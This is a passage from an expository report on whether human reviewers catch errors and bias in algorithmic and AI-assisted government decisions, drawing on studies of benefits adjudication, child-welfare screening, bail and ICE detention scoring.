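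Three more assumptions are that the people involved know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to protect the person affected. Quotas for completed cases can weaken that intention. Another assumption is that the technology will operate under the conditions its designers expected. When it doesn't, e can rise without anyone noticing, and a risk score built on earlier cases may stop working at the same time.

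The last two assumptions are that people and machines work better together and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. The first does not hold in the model, where review raised the error rate from 8 percent to 8.6 percent. The second is partly true. If the software were wrong in 30 percent of cases, the same reviewers would reduce the error rate to 18.5 percent. That would still be more than twice the error rate of the 8 percent system without review, so the agency would do better to buy or build better software.

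### When general-purpose AI does the analysis

In the model, a 15-minute review is possible because checking a recommendation is faster than producing one. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this is no longer true for much of the work that agencies now give to *general-purpose AI*, which is built on large language models and can attempt almost any task described in words. They write about British policing but expect the same problem in other public services. Their preprint has not yet passed peer review.

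An older, narrow tool, they say, produces a score whose accuracy is known, and the official adds information that the tool didn't have. The official only has to decide whether the score makes sense in context, not check how the tool produced it. General-purpose AI does the official's own analytical work, such as summarizing a case file or assessing a risk in fluent prose. To find an error in that analysis, the reviewer has to know the correct analysis already, in which case she didn't need the AI, or work it out independently, which is the job the AI was supposed to save her.

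From this they conclude that an agency can't have both the full productivity gain and meaningful oversight of the same work. They recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers can show how it behaves in specific police tasks, and using narrow tools where available.

The model supports them for a single case. If meaningful review takes 60 minutes, the examiner saves no time. A 15-minute review saves time, but the reviewer may be judging little more than whether the summary sounds right. The argument is probably strongest for omissions. If a summary cites a surgery on page 412 of a medical file, an examiner can confirm it in a minute, but she has to read the other 999 pages to confirm that the summary left out nothing important.

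The argument is weaker for a whole caseload, because an agency doesn't have to divide its examiners' time equally among claims. Suppose they spend no time on the 80,000 low-risk claims and decide the 20,000 high-risk ones, where errors are most common, without seeing the AI's answer. This takes 20,000 hours, less than the 25,000 needed to skim every claim. If the examiners are wrong in 5 percent of the claims they decide, the error rate for the whole caseload is 3.4 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for skimming. The agency also keeps 80 percent of the time saving.

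An examiner error rate of 5 percent may be optimistic, since claims that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If examiners are wrong in 15 percent of the risky claims, the final error rate is 5.4 percent, which is still lower than with no review. The plan stops reducing errors only when the examiners' error rate on those claims reaches the AI's 28 percent.

Relins and Birks would probably object to the risk score. They argue that nobody can calculate the accuracy of open-ended text, because it has no agreed standard of correctness, and that an agency that can't measure errors can't predict where they will occur. That seems right for something like an intelligence assessment but less convincing for benefit claims, which end in an award, a denial or a dollar amount. An agency can decide those claims again and count the differences, even if an AI summary influenced the original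 result. The correct answer is sometimes disputed, but that was also true before examiners had AI.

They also point out that any revision to a model can change its behavior. If an agency relies on selective review, each update could cause the risk score to select the wrong fifth of the claims, so the agency would need to review a new random sample each time. In the model of review hours, each sample takes about 2,350 hours. Four updates a year would therefore take 9,400 of the 80,000 hours the agency saves, leaving a saving of 70,600.

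However, most claimants would get no human review before the decision under this plan. The National Academy of Social Insurance task force would reject it for that reason, since it wants a person to decide every consequential case. The agency could compromise by letting the software issue low-risk awards and requiring a person to decide every denial. If 60 percent of the claims in the model were denials and each took an hour to decide, the agency would need 60,000 hours for them and keep at most 40 percent of its saving.

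## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors and bias

An agency can use the break-even condition to work out how good its reviewers have to be, but only tests on people can show whether they are that good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.

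### Green's case against relying on oversight

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Green thinks this protects very little, because an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve the software's decisions without really reviewing them.

Other policies let staff override the algorithm's advice. The research Green reviews suggests that people often reject such advice when it is accurate and accept it when it is wrong. The advice can still make their predictions more accurate on average, but when they override it, they are usually wrong.

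The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight but don't define it. They generally suggest that the overseer should be free to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the evidence. Green argues that most officials can already disagree, that explanations often increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Advice can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated court decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

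The European Data Protection Supervisor defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. By that definition, an agency can't know whether its oversight is meaningful until it has compared decisions made with oversight to decisions made without it.

Green also objects that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score has no use if it changes no sentences, because it can't improve them without changing some.

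He also argues that oversight shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the companies and the chief had put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing. The agency would first rule out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well open and rigorous tests support it, given the stakes.

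| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Rely mainly on the algorithm, perhaps with light supervision | Let people decide, unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Let people decide, unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions | Let people decide alone |

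The agency would also need evidence that the planned oversight works. It would then publish the justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. The internal review in M-25-21 is much less demanding.

Green's first objection is a claim about human performance, so experiments can test it. The second would apply even if reviewers were excellent, because a well-supervised system can still be one that a government shouldn't use. The word "reliable" in the first objection sets a high standard. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors and almost never changes a correct answer to a wrong one doesn't meet it, but she may still be worth employing.

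### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks for the researchers. In one, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and chose how much, if any, to repay. The hiring professionals tried to pick people who had completed many sums, and the lenders tried to pick people who had repaid a lot.

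The researchers trained two kinds of AI system on these results. The "generic" AI used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic AI. The AI graded each characteristic it used and gave every applicant an overall grade. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

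| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid to lenders | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Units repaid if lenders had followed the advice | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed if hirers had followed the advice | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals who worked alone did no better than chance, and those with AI advice did no better than those without it. They would have done better by following the advice, though the reported results probably overstate the software's accuracy. The researchers didn't set aside a separate group of applicants for testing, so the models were probably tested on the same applicants they were trained on.

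Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. This looks like the opposite of automation bias, and the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) calls it algorithm aversion.

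The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favored women and Germans, although the lenders showed no significant bias by gender or nationality. The fair AI removed the bias against men. The generic AI led the professionals to choose men more often and Italians less often.

The size of the gender effect is uncertain. According to the conference paper, the generic AI turned the bias against men into a bias against women. In the longer report's detailed results, the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male professionals. In both accounts, the generic AI increased discrimination against Italians. The fair AI, which ignored nationality, didn't reduce German professionals' bias against Italians.

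In this experiment, people rejected nearly half of the software's strongest recommendations, but some of its bias still affected their decisions. Their own preferences influenced them about as much with AI advice as without it, so the software's bias was added to theirs. A similar rejection rate at an agency would therefore not be enough to show that its reviewers were thinking independently.

The professionals didn't seem to know how the advice had affected them. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. People rated the generic AI and the fair AI equally fair, even though the researchers had told them how each worked. A staff survey would therefore be a poor way to find out whether reviewers defer to software.

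In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. They also wanted to know whether their decisions were correct and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test this recommendation, though it seems sensible.

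### Following advice that fits a prior belief

People may follow a machine's advice when it fits what they already believe and ignore it otherwise, which is called *selective adherence*. In experiments cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this against automation bias.

In the first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, so the experiment did not show that people trust machines too readily.

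The second experiment produced the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made participants more careful. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone suggests.

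*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition.

If an officer's intuition comes from long experience, the officer has reason to question a recommendation that contradicts it. Selten and his coauthors accept that officers who rely on their intuition might correct faulty advice, but conclude that such officers also limit how much a fair system can reduce human bias. The value of their review depends on whether their intuitions are accurate, which the experiment can't settle.

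When the prior belief is a stereotype, an agency could miss the harm even if it measured detection rates for each group. Suppose software makes 100 wrongful denials and 100 wrongful awards in each of two groups. In the first group, reviewers catch 60 of the denials and 30 of the awards. In the second, which they regard with more suspicion, they catch 30 of the denials and 60 of the awards. The overall detection rate is 45 percent for both groups, but 70 people in the second group still wrongly lose benefits, compared with 40 in the first. To detect this difference, the agency would have to measure wrongful denials and wrongful awards separately.

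### Language-model advice, timed

Many earlier experiments gave people a score or a prediction. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the laboratory effects of such advice as modest. In one study, people changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases. In another, by Green and Chen, advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

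Language models can also supply evidence for a recommendation, such as a quotation from the file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on work fairly similar to benefits adjudication. A *default judgment* is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 percent of defendants respond, so court staff may be the only people who check whether the debt collector has met the legal requirements.

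The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case verifying more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues asked trained law students to review 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three students assessed each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. By that standard, 4 percent of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent should have ended in a smaller award, and 32 percent contained errors that the debt collector should have corrected before judgment.

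The AI assistant reads the filings, which average about 55 pages, and recommends whether a case meets each of seven requirements. It highlights the supporting quotations and tables in the original documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. The gains were largest where users had to search the documents extensively, with errors falling by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent.

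This is good evidence that checking an AI's work can take less time than doing it by hand. But if the 25.9 percent saving carried over to claims that take an hour, a review would take about 44 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes assumed in the earlier model.

Better average accuracy also doesn't prove that people are catching the assistant's mistakes. Suppose students working alone are right 85 percent of the time and an assistant is right 95 percent of the time. A student who accepts every recommendation will become 10 percentage points more accurate without catching any of the assistant's errors. That may be a good result for a court that wants fewer wrongful judgments, but an agency that has told the public its staff will catch the software's errors would be failing to do what it said.

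The type of AI assistance also seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A disability agency choosing between tools that highlight or summarize medical evidence should probably try highlighting first.

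### Tests of remedies

Green cites two studies in which people and algorithms performed better together when people were asked to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Making a full decision first, though, uses up all the time the software would save. A quick provisional answer would take less time, but an examiner who has only skimmed the file may have little basis for questioning the software's recommendation.

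Studies that Green cites found that explaining why the software reached its answer didn't help people use algorithmic predictions, and that showing people how the model worked made them worse at finding its errors. In the Dutch police experiment, such explanations had no effect on trust.

Worledge and colleagues cite more encouraging results for explanations that let people verify an answer. The explanation that a claimant "can do light work because her symptoms are stable" gives an examiner a reason to agree but no way to check it, unless it links to the doctor's note. Their assistant can also expose some omissions, because it works through a fixed list of requirements and flags any for which it finds too little evidence. This checklist approach would be easier to apply to the medical criteria in Social Security's listings than to the open question of whether someone can still work.

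Making people accountable can have unwanted effects. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment on workers' concern for how they look to others. Workers chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The treated group relied less on the AI. The difference was equivalent to overruling 14 percent of the recommendations that the untreated group had accepted. Lower reliance is an improvement only if the rejected advice is mostly bad, and an examiner who worries about seeming lazy may reject good advice too.

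Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. The requirement could discourage careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software the easiest way to finish a case. An agency that wanted to treat both choices equally could ask reviewers for a short reason in a random sample of the cases where they accept the recommendation.

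According to research Green cites, training reduces automation bias somewhat but doesn't eliminate it. Planted errors are more useful for measuring how well reviewers catch errors than for helping them catch more. The evidence for each of these remedies is too weak for an agency to assume that adopting it will solve the problem.

### What short tasks can show about adjudicators

The Joint Research Centre's experiment may understate how well trained staff can review automated decisions. The professionals in it used facts such as age and income to predict how many sums a stranger had completed, and their expertise gave them no advantage over chance. A trained disability examiner applies written rules to medical evidence, which should give her a better basis for disagreeing with software.

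The experiment may overstate their performance in other respects. Twelve choices are too few for boredom or habit to set in, and nobody had a quota or a backlog. The law students in the Los Angeles study also had more time and resources than court staff. An attorney with four minutes might gain more from the assistant than a student did, since she has little time to search the documents herself, but she might also have no time to open its citations.

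The stakes were also low. Hiring professionals earned an average of €6.00 and lenders €4.40, according to the conference paper, and an applicant who lost out missed a few euros. In a real agency, a wrongful denial can leave someone without income, which should make examiners more careful. But staff may also fear being blamed for departing from the software, and small payments can't reproduce that fear.

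Short experiments are better at testing whether a safeguard works by default. Because researchers assign people to groups at random and know the correct answers, they can separate the effect of the advice from differences between reviewers or cases. The Joint Research Centre's results are enough to reject the assumption that a professional with the final say will remove a system's bias, but an agency can't use them to predict its own examiners' detection rate.

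Before deployment, as Green wants, an agency could test how well its examiners catch the software's errors by running a trial on old claims whose correct outcomes senior examiners have agreed on. To estimate a detection rate of around 50 percent to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 384 wrong recommendations. If errors are as common in the trial as in the software's real output, say 8 percent, the trial needs 4,800 claims. At 15 minutes each, that takes 1,200 hours, or 1.2 percent of the time needed to decide 100,000 claims by hand. The same trial would measure the false override rate to within about 0.6 percentage points if the true rate were 5 percent. Because examiners differ, the agency should spread the claims among many of them and allow for somewhat wider margins.

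The agency could save time by making errors more common in the trial, but examiners would then be more alert than in ordinary work, and the detection rate would look too high. It should also not tell them which claims belong to the trial. Even a careful trial measures examiners who are new to the software, so the agency would have to repeat it after they had used the software for a year or two.

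## What officials did with algorithmic advice in practice

Several studies have examined how officials responded to algorithmic scores or recommendations in real cases. Most concern child-welfare workers and judges in state and local government. The main federal example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which used software to recommend whom to detain.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

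Workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to *screen in* each report, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses government records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history, to estimate the chance that officials will remove a child from the home and the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

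For a time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the family's records, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high, often only slightly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether people catch a machine's errors. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 27,575 records, each for one child in one report, from January 2015 to December 2017, and excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

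Workers took the tool into account when choosing cases. They screened in about 45 percent of children both before and after its introduction, but among children whose recalculated score was in the range for mandatory investigation, the rate rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Workers were good at noticing children whose risk the tool had underestimated. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the children whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated children they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators' decisions are stronger evidence than agreement with the recalculated score, because the investigators had visited the families.

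Workers were worse at rejecting false alarms. They declined to investigate 34 percent of all children flagged as mandatory, and 43 percent of those flagged only because of the fault. If the recalculated flag counts as the correct answer, the second figure is the detection rate, and the false override rate was probably around 30 percent. By the break-even condition, overrides at these rates reduce errors only if more than about four in ten flags are false. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers, because the county had asked them to decide whether an investigation was needed, with the risk score as just one consideration.

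De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They also had time to read those records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers trained with the score might do worse. The data also end only 17 months after the tool arrived, which may be too soon for complacency to develop.

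The workers corrected individual cases but apparently did not discover that the tool was broken. It showed them a score but none of the inputs, so they could not see the false zeros. Human review of each case therefore reduced the harm from the fault but did not replace monitoring of the system.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others used Allegheny's data to study whether workers' discretion reduced or increased racial disparities. After they published their results in 2022, the county told them that some of the data contained errors, so they repeated the analysis with corrected data. The table shows the new results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

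| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers' decisions had a much smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. But the gap in their decisions was almost the same before the county introduced the tool, so the workers mainly kept the tool from widening it.

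The simulation assumes that the county would investigate every child the tool rates as high risk, which would be 58 percent of all children, far more than the workers investigated. A stricter cutoff would probably narrow the gap between Black and white children somewhat. If the county investigated only the children flagged as mandatory, it would still investigate 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

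It is less clear whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool was more accurate, at 51.0 percent to the workers' 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4 percent to the tool's 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from this comparison. An investigation can lead to a child's removal, which makes the prediction look correct. The workers were also not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

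*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. This may be because a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children, when they might otherwise have relied on a stereotype. The effect may depend on the workers' training and beliefs, since those in the experiment seemed to care about treating families fairly.

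Workers reduced the software's bias in one place, while software reduced the workers' bias in another, so an agency can't assume that either will correct the other.

### Judges who overrode the score

Judges' overrides of algorithmic advice have a worse record. In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant must wait for trial in jail. These decisions are hard to check because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have missed court or committed a new crime if released.

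Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with this problem and applied them to bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

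That result supports Ben Green's view that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases, but it also suggests that some people are good at choosing when to override. An agency could try giving those people more discretion, but it would need many cases per person to identify them. If a judge overrides 50 recommendations and half of the overrides are right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so skill could easily be mistaken for luck.

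In Virginia, judges received scores estimating how likely people convicted of felonies were to offend again. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not reduce incarceration or detectably improve public safety. An earlier version of the paper shows that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac write that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

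The state wanted the scores to lower prison populations, not just redistribute sentences. Judges were explicitly told this, according to Harvard's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), which announced a talk by Stevenson. The judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge might think that a young defendant deserves leniency even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Such an override could be a reasonable moral judgment and still count as a mistake in a study that measures only new crimes.

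Overrides can also increase disparities between groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often. Individual judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

People may also correct errors more in one direction than the other. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offenses. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, caught underestimates of risk more reliably than overestimates.

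### How ICE scored people for detention

The law requires ICE to detain some people while the government tries to deport them, and lets the agency decide whether to detain the rest. By January 2013 ICE had introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to make these decisions more consistent and limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to flee. The assessment is separate from the Hurricane Score, which ICE has since retired.

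Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, published the tool's rules after suing for the records. The assessment has five main parts:

1. An officer asks about and looks for special vulnerabilities, such as a serious illness.
2. The software checks whether the law requires detention.
3. It scores the danger to the public, mostly from criminal history.
4. It scores the risk that the person will flee.
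5. It combines the results into a recommendation to detain or release the person, sometimes with a bond, or leaves the decision to a supervisor.

A supervisor then approves or changes the recommendation, so a human reviews every case. These decisions covered 350,000 to 450,000 people a year and were often final in practice. Detained people have to request a hearing before an immigration judge, and many have no lawyer to help them. The judge doesn't see the tool's result. In hearings held from 2001 until about 2020, judges refused bond in about 54 percent of cases.

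The supervisors didn't reliably stop the software's errors. Evans and Koulish found that the software wrongly classed some people with domestic violence charges as subject to mandatory detention, though Congress had excluded those charges. The people affected had to insist on a hearing when their paperwork listed them as ineligible for one.

### Overrides that changed the software

Many overrides restored ICE's previous practice rather than correcting the tool's mistakes. Evans and Koulish report that during the rollout, ICE told supervisors they could override the recommendations to follow existing local policy on detention and bond. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analyzed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers and supervisors disagreed more often when the tool rated someone low risk than high risk.

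How often officers disagreed with the algorithm also varied with things unrelated to the person's risk. Under one version of the tool, they disagreed somewhat more often on Thursdays and less often on Fridays. Their rate of disagreement rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 presidential election approached. The rate also depended on the mix of cases in the local office, even when the algorithm stayed the same. For example, an officer who had just read a violent offender's file might become more reluctant to release the next person.

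Vice reports that officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the tool's decisions in its first year, and that in nearly 20 percent of cases the software made no recommendation to detain or release. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6 percent.

ICE had edited the software to make officers disagree with it less often, so the drop doesn't show that the tool became more accurate. Evans and Koulish found that ICE changed the scores for some crimes and the cutoffs for each risk level, so characteristics once rated low risk were now rated moderate. ICE also narrowed the categories in which the tool recommended release or bond and left more of those decisions to supervisors. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and later changes, but received no documents that explained them. The DHS inspector general's 2015 report, *U.S. Immigration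 and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*, called the tool "time consuming, resource intensive, and not effective" for deciding whom to release.

According to The Intercept (2020), ICE removed its tool's option to recommend bond in 2015 and its option to recommend release on June 5, 2017. The tool could then recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. After ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, the tool recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases.

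Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and after the change to ICE's risk assessment software. Because the change happened overnight, a sudden jump in detention was probably due to the software and not to a gradual change in the people ICE arrested. Including releases on bond, ICE released about 10 percent of people before the change and about 5 percent afterward.

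Officers could still override the tool but did so only slightly more often than before, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse them when they chose release. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges so rarely reject a recommendation to detain. In the Virginia sentencing study, by comparison, judges rejected 57 percent of recommendations for an alternative to prison and 27 percent of recommendations against an alternative.

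Hausman couldn't compare nationalities or races because the data didn't include them. He also couldn't separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of simultaneous changes to the flight-risk score. Still, his results are strong evidence that ICE halved its release rate by changing software, while people were still involved in every decision.

Later, ICE often didn't complete the assessment. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes a June 2024 inspector general report that found no assessment for 33 percent of detained people. ICE had released 3 percent of those whom the tool recommended detaining. The inspector general worried about the release of dangerous people, and Evans and Koulish about needless detention, but both found that ICE could not show its decisions were consistent. According to HSToday, the office that had overseen the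 assessments closed in January 2017, and ICE never reassigned its oversight work.

### What makes an override useful

The Allegheny workers had relevant information that the faulty score lacked. A judge or detention officer may also know something the score doesn't reflect, such as that a defendant has just found a job, but may give too much weight to an impression from a brief meeting. Agencies can make sound overrides more likely by giving reviewers the original documents as well as the score, and by asking them to record the specific fact that justifies an override. An auditor can then check whether the fact was true and whether the software already had it.

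Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. In detention cases, officials may hear that someone they released committed a new crime, but they never find out that someone they detained would have come to court. Officials who learn only about mistaken releases will probably become more cautious each year without becoming more accurate. Child-welfare workers can in principle get better feedback, because an investigator visits the family and decides whether it needs services. Benefits agencies can do better still by telling examiners the results of re-decision samples, which cover both awards and denials.

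Officials are blamed more for releasing someone who commits a crime than for detaining someone needlessly, since the crime can make the news and the detention rarely does. Koulish and Calvo think fear of a public outcry helps explain why ICE officers rejected low-risk ratings more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra scrutiny did not make the algorithm's use more effective.

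A recommendation can also protect an official from blame. Kentucky gave its judges algorithmic bail recommendations in some cases but not others, and Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared the two. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that judges changed their decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. The recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant, but if a release turned out badly, the judge could say it had been officially recommended.

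The protection from blame that a recommendation gives officials can be useful if the recommendation is sound and they would otherwise be too afraid to follow it. It becomes dangerous when an agency recommends detention for nearly everyone, as ICE did, because it then protects officers who detain people needlessly. Benefits agencies have a similar problem. Social Security's quality checks before payment miss wrongful denials, so an examiner is more likely to hear about a wrongful award.

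Workload affects whether a reviewer can use this information. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too heavily on automated advice. They think it was important that Allegheny's workers had time to read the records, but they couldn't test how much it mattered. An agency that gives its staff the original file but only five minutes to read it probably hasn't reproduced Allegheny's conditions.

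### Why the override rate is a poor measure

ICE's experience shows how an override rate can fall without oversight getting better. Suppose officers override 60 percent of recommendations to release and none of the recommendations to detain. If the tool recommends release in 20 percent of cases, the override rate is 12 percent and officers release 8 percent of people. If the agency then edits the tool to recommend release in only 5 percent of cases, and officers behave as before, the override rate falls to 3 percent and the share released to 2 percent.

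A high override rate is no more informative than a low one, because overrides can introduce errors as well as fix them. Agencies should at least report overrides separately by direction, because an overall rate would hide a pattern like ICE's.

Even counting overrides can be difficult. *Triage Score* (2026), which studies a pretrial risk score in Utah, points out that a defendant may stay in jail for reasons unrelated to the judge's view of the score. The arrest may have violated the terms of an earlier release, or the defendant may need a psychiatric evaluation. An analyst who looked only at who remained in jail could mistake some of these cases for overrides.

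A randomized trial, in which officials see the score only in randomly chosen cases, gives a clearer answer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) presents methods for analyzing such trials. It applies them to an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, a score that judges consult before a defendant's trial.

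The Utah study also included a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment. *Triage Score* describes how to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone. It also uses generative AI to account for information in police affidavits, the written statements that justify an arrest. A judge who seems to be ignoring the score may instead be responding to something in the affidavit.

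A benefits agency could run a similar trial by hiding the software's recommendation from examiners in a random sample of claims. It would also need to decide a sample of claims from each group again, because the trial would show whether the software changed decisions but not whether the new decisions were right. Unlike a bail court, the agency can check its denials as well as its awards, since the medical evidence is in the file either way.

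## Bias found by comparing outcomes across groups

An examiner can check hundreds of recommendations without noticing that the software makes more mistakes about one group than another. Detecting this requires an *outcome audit*, which compares an agency's past decisions or error rates across groups.

### Why single cases hide bias

Suppose software decides claims from two groups of 10,000 people, and 6,000 people in each group should qualify.

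| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who should qualify | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrongly denied | 300 | 600 |
| Rightly denied | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Qualified people who lose | 5% | 10% |
| Denials that are wrong | 7.3% | 13.6% |

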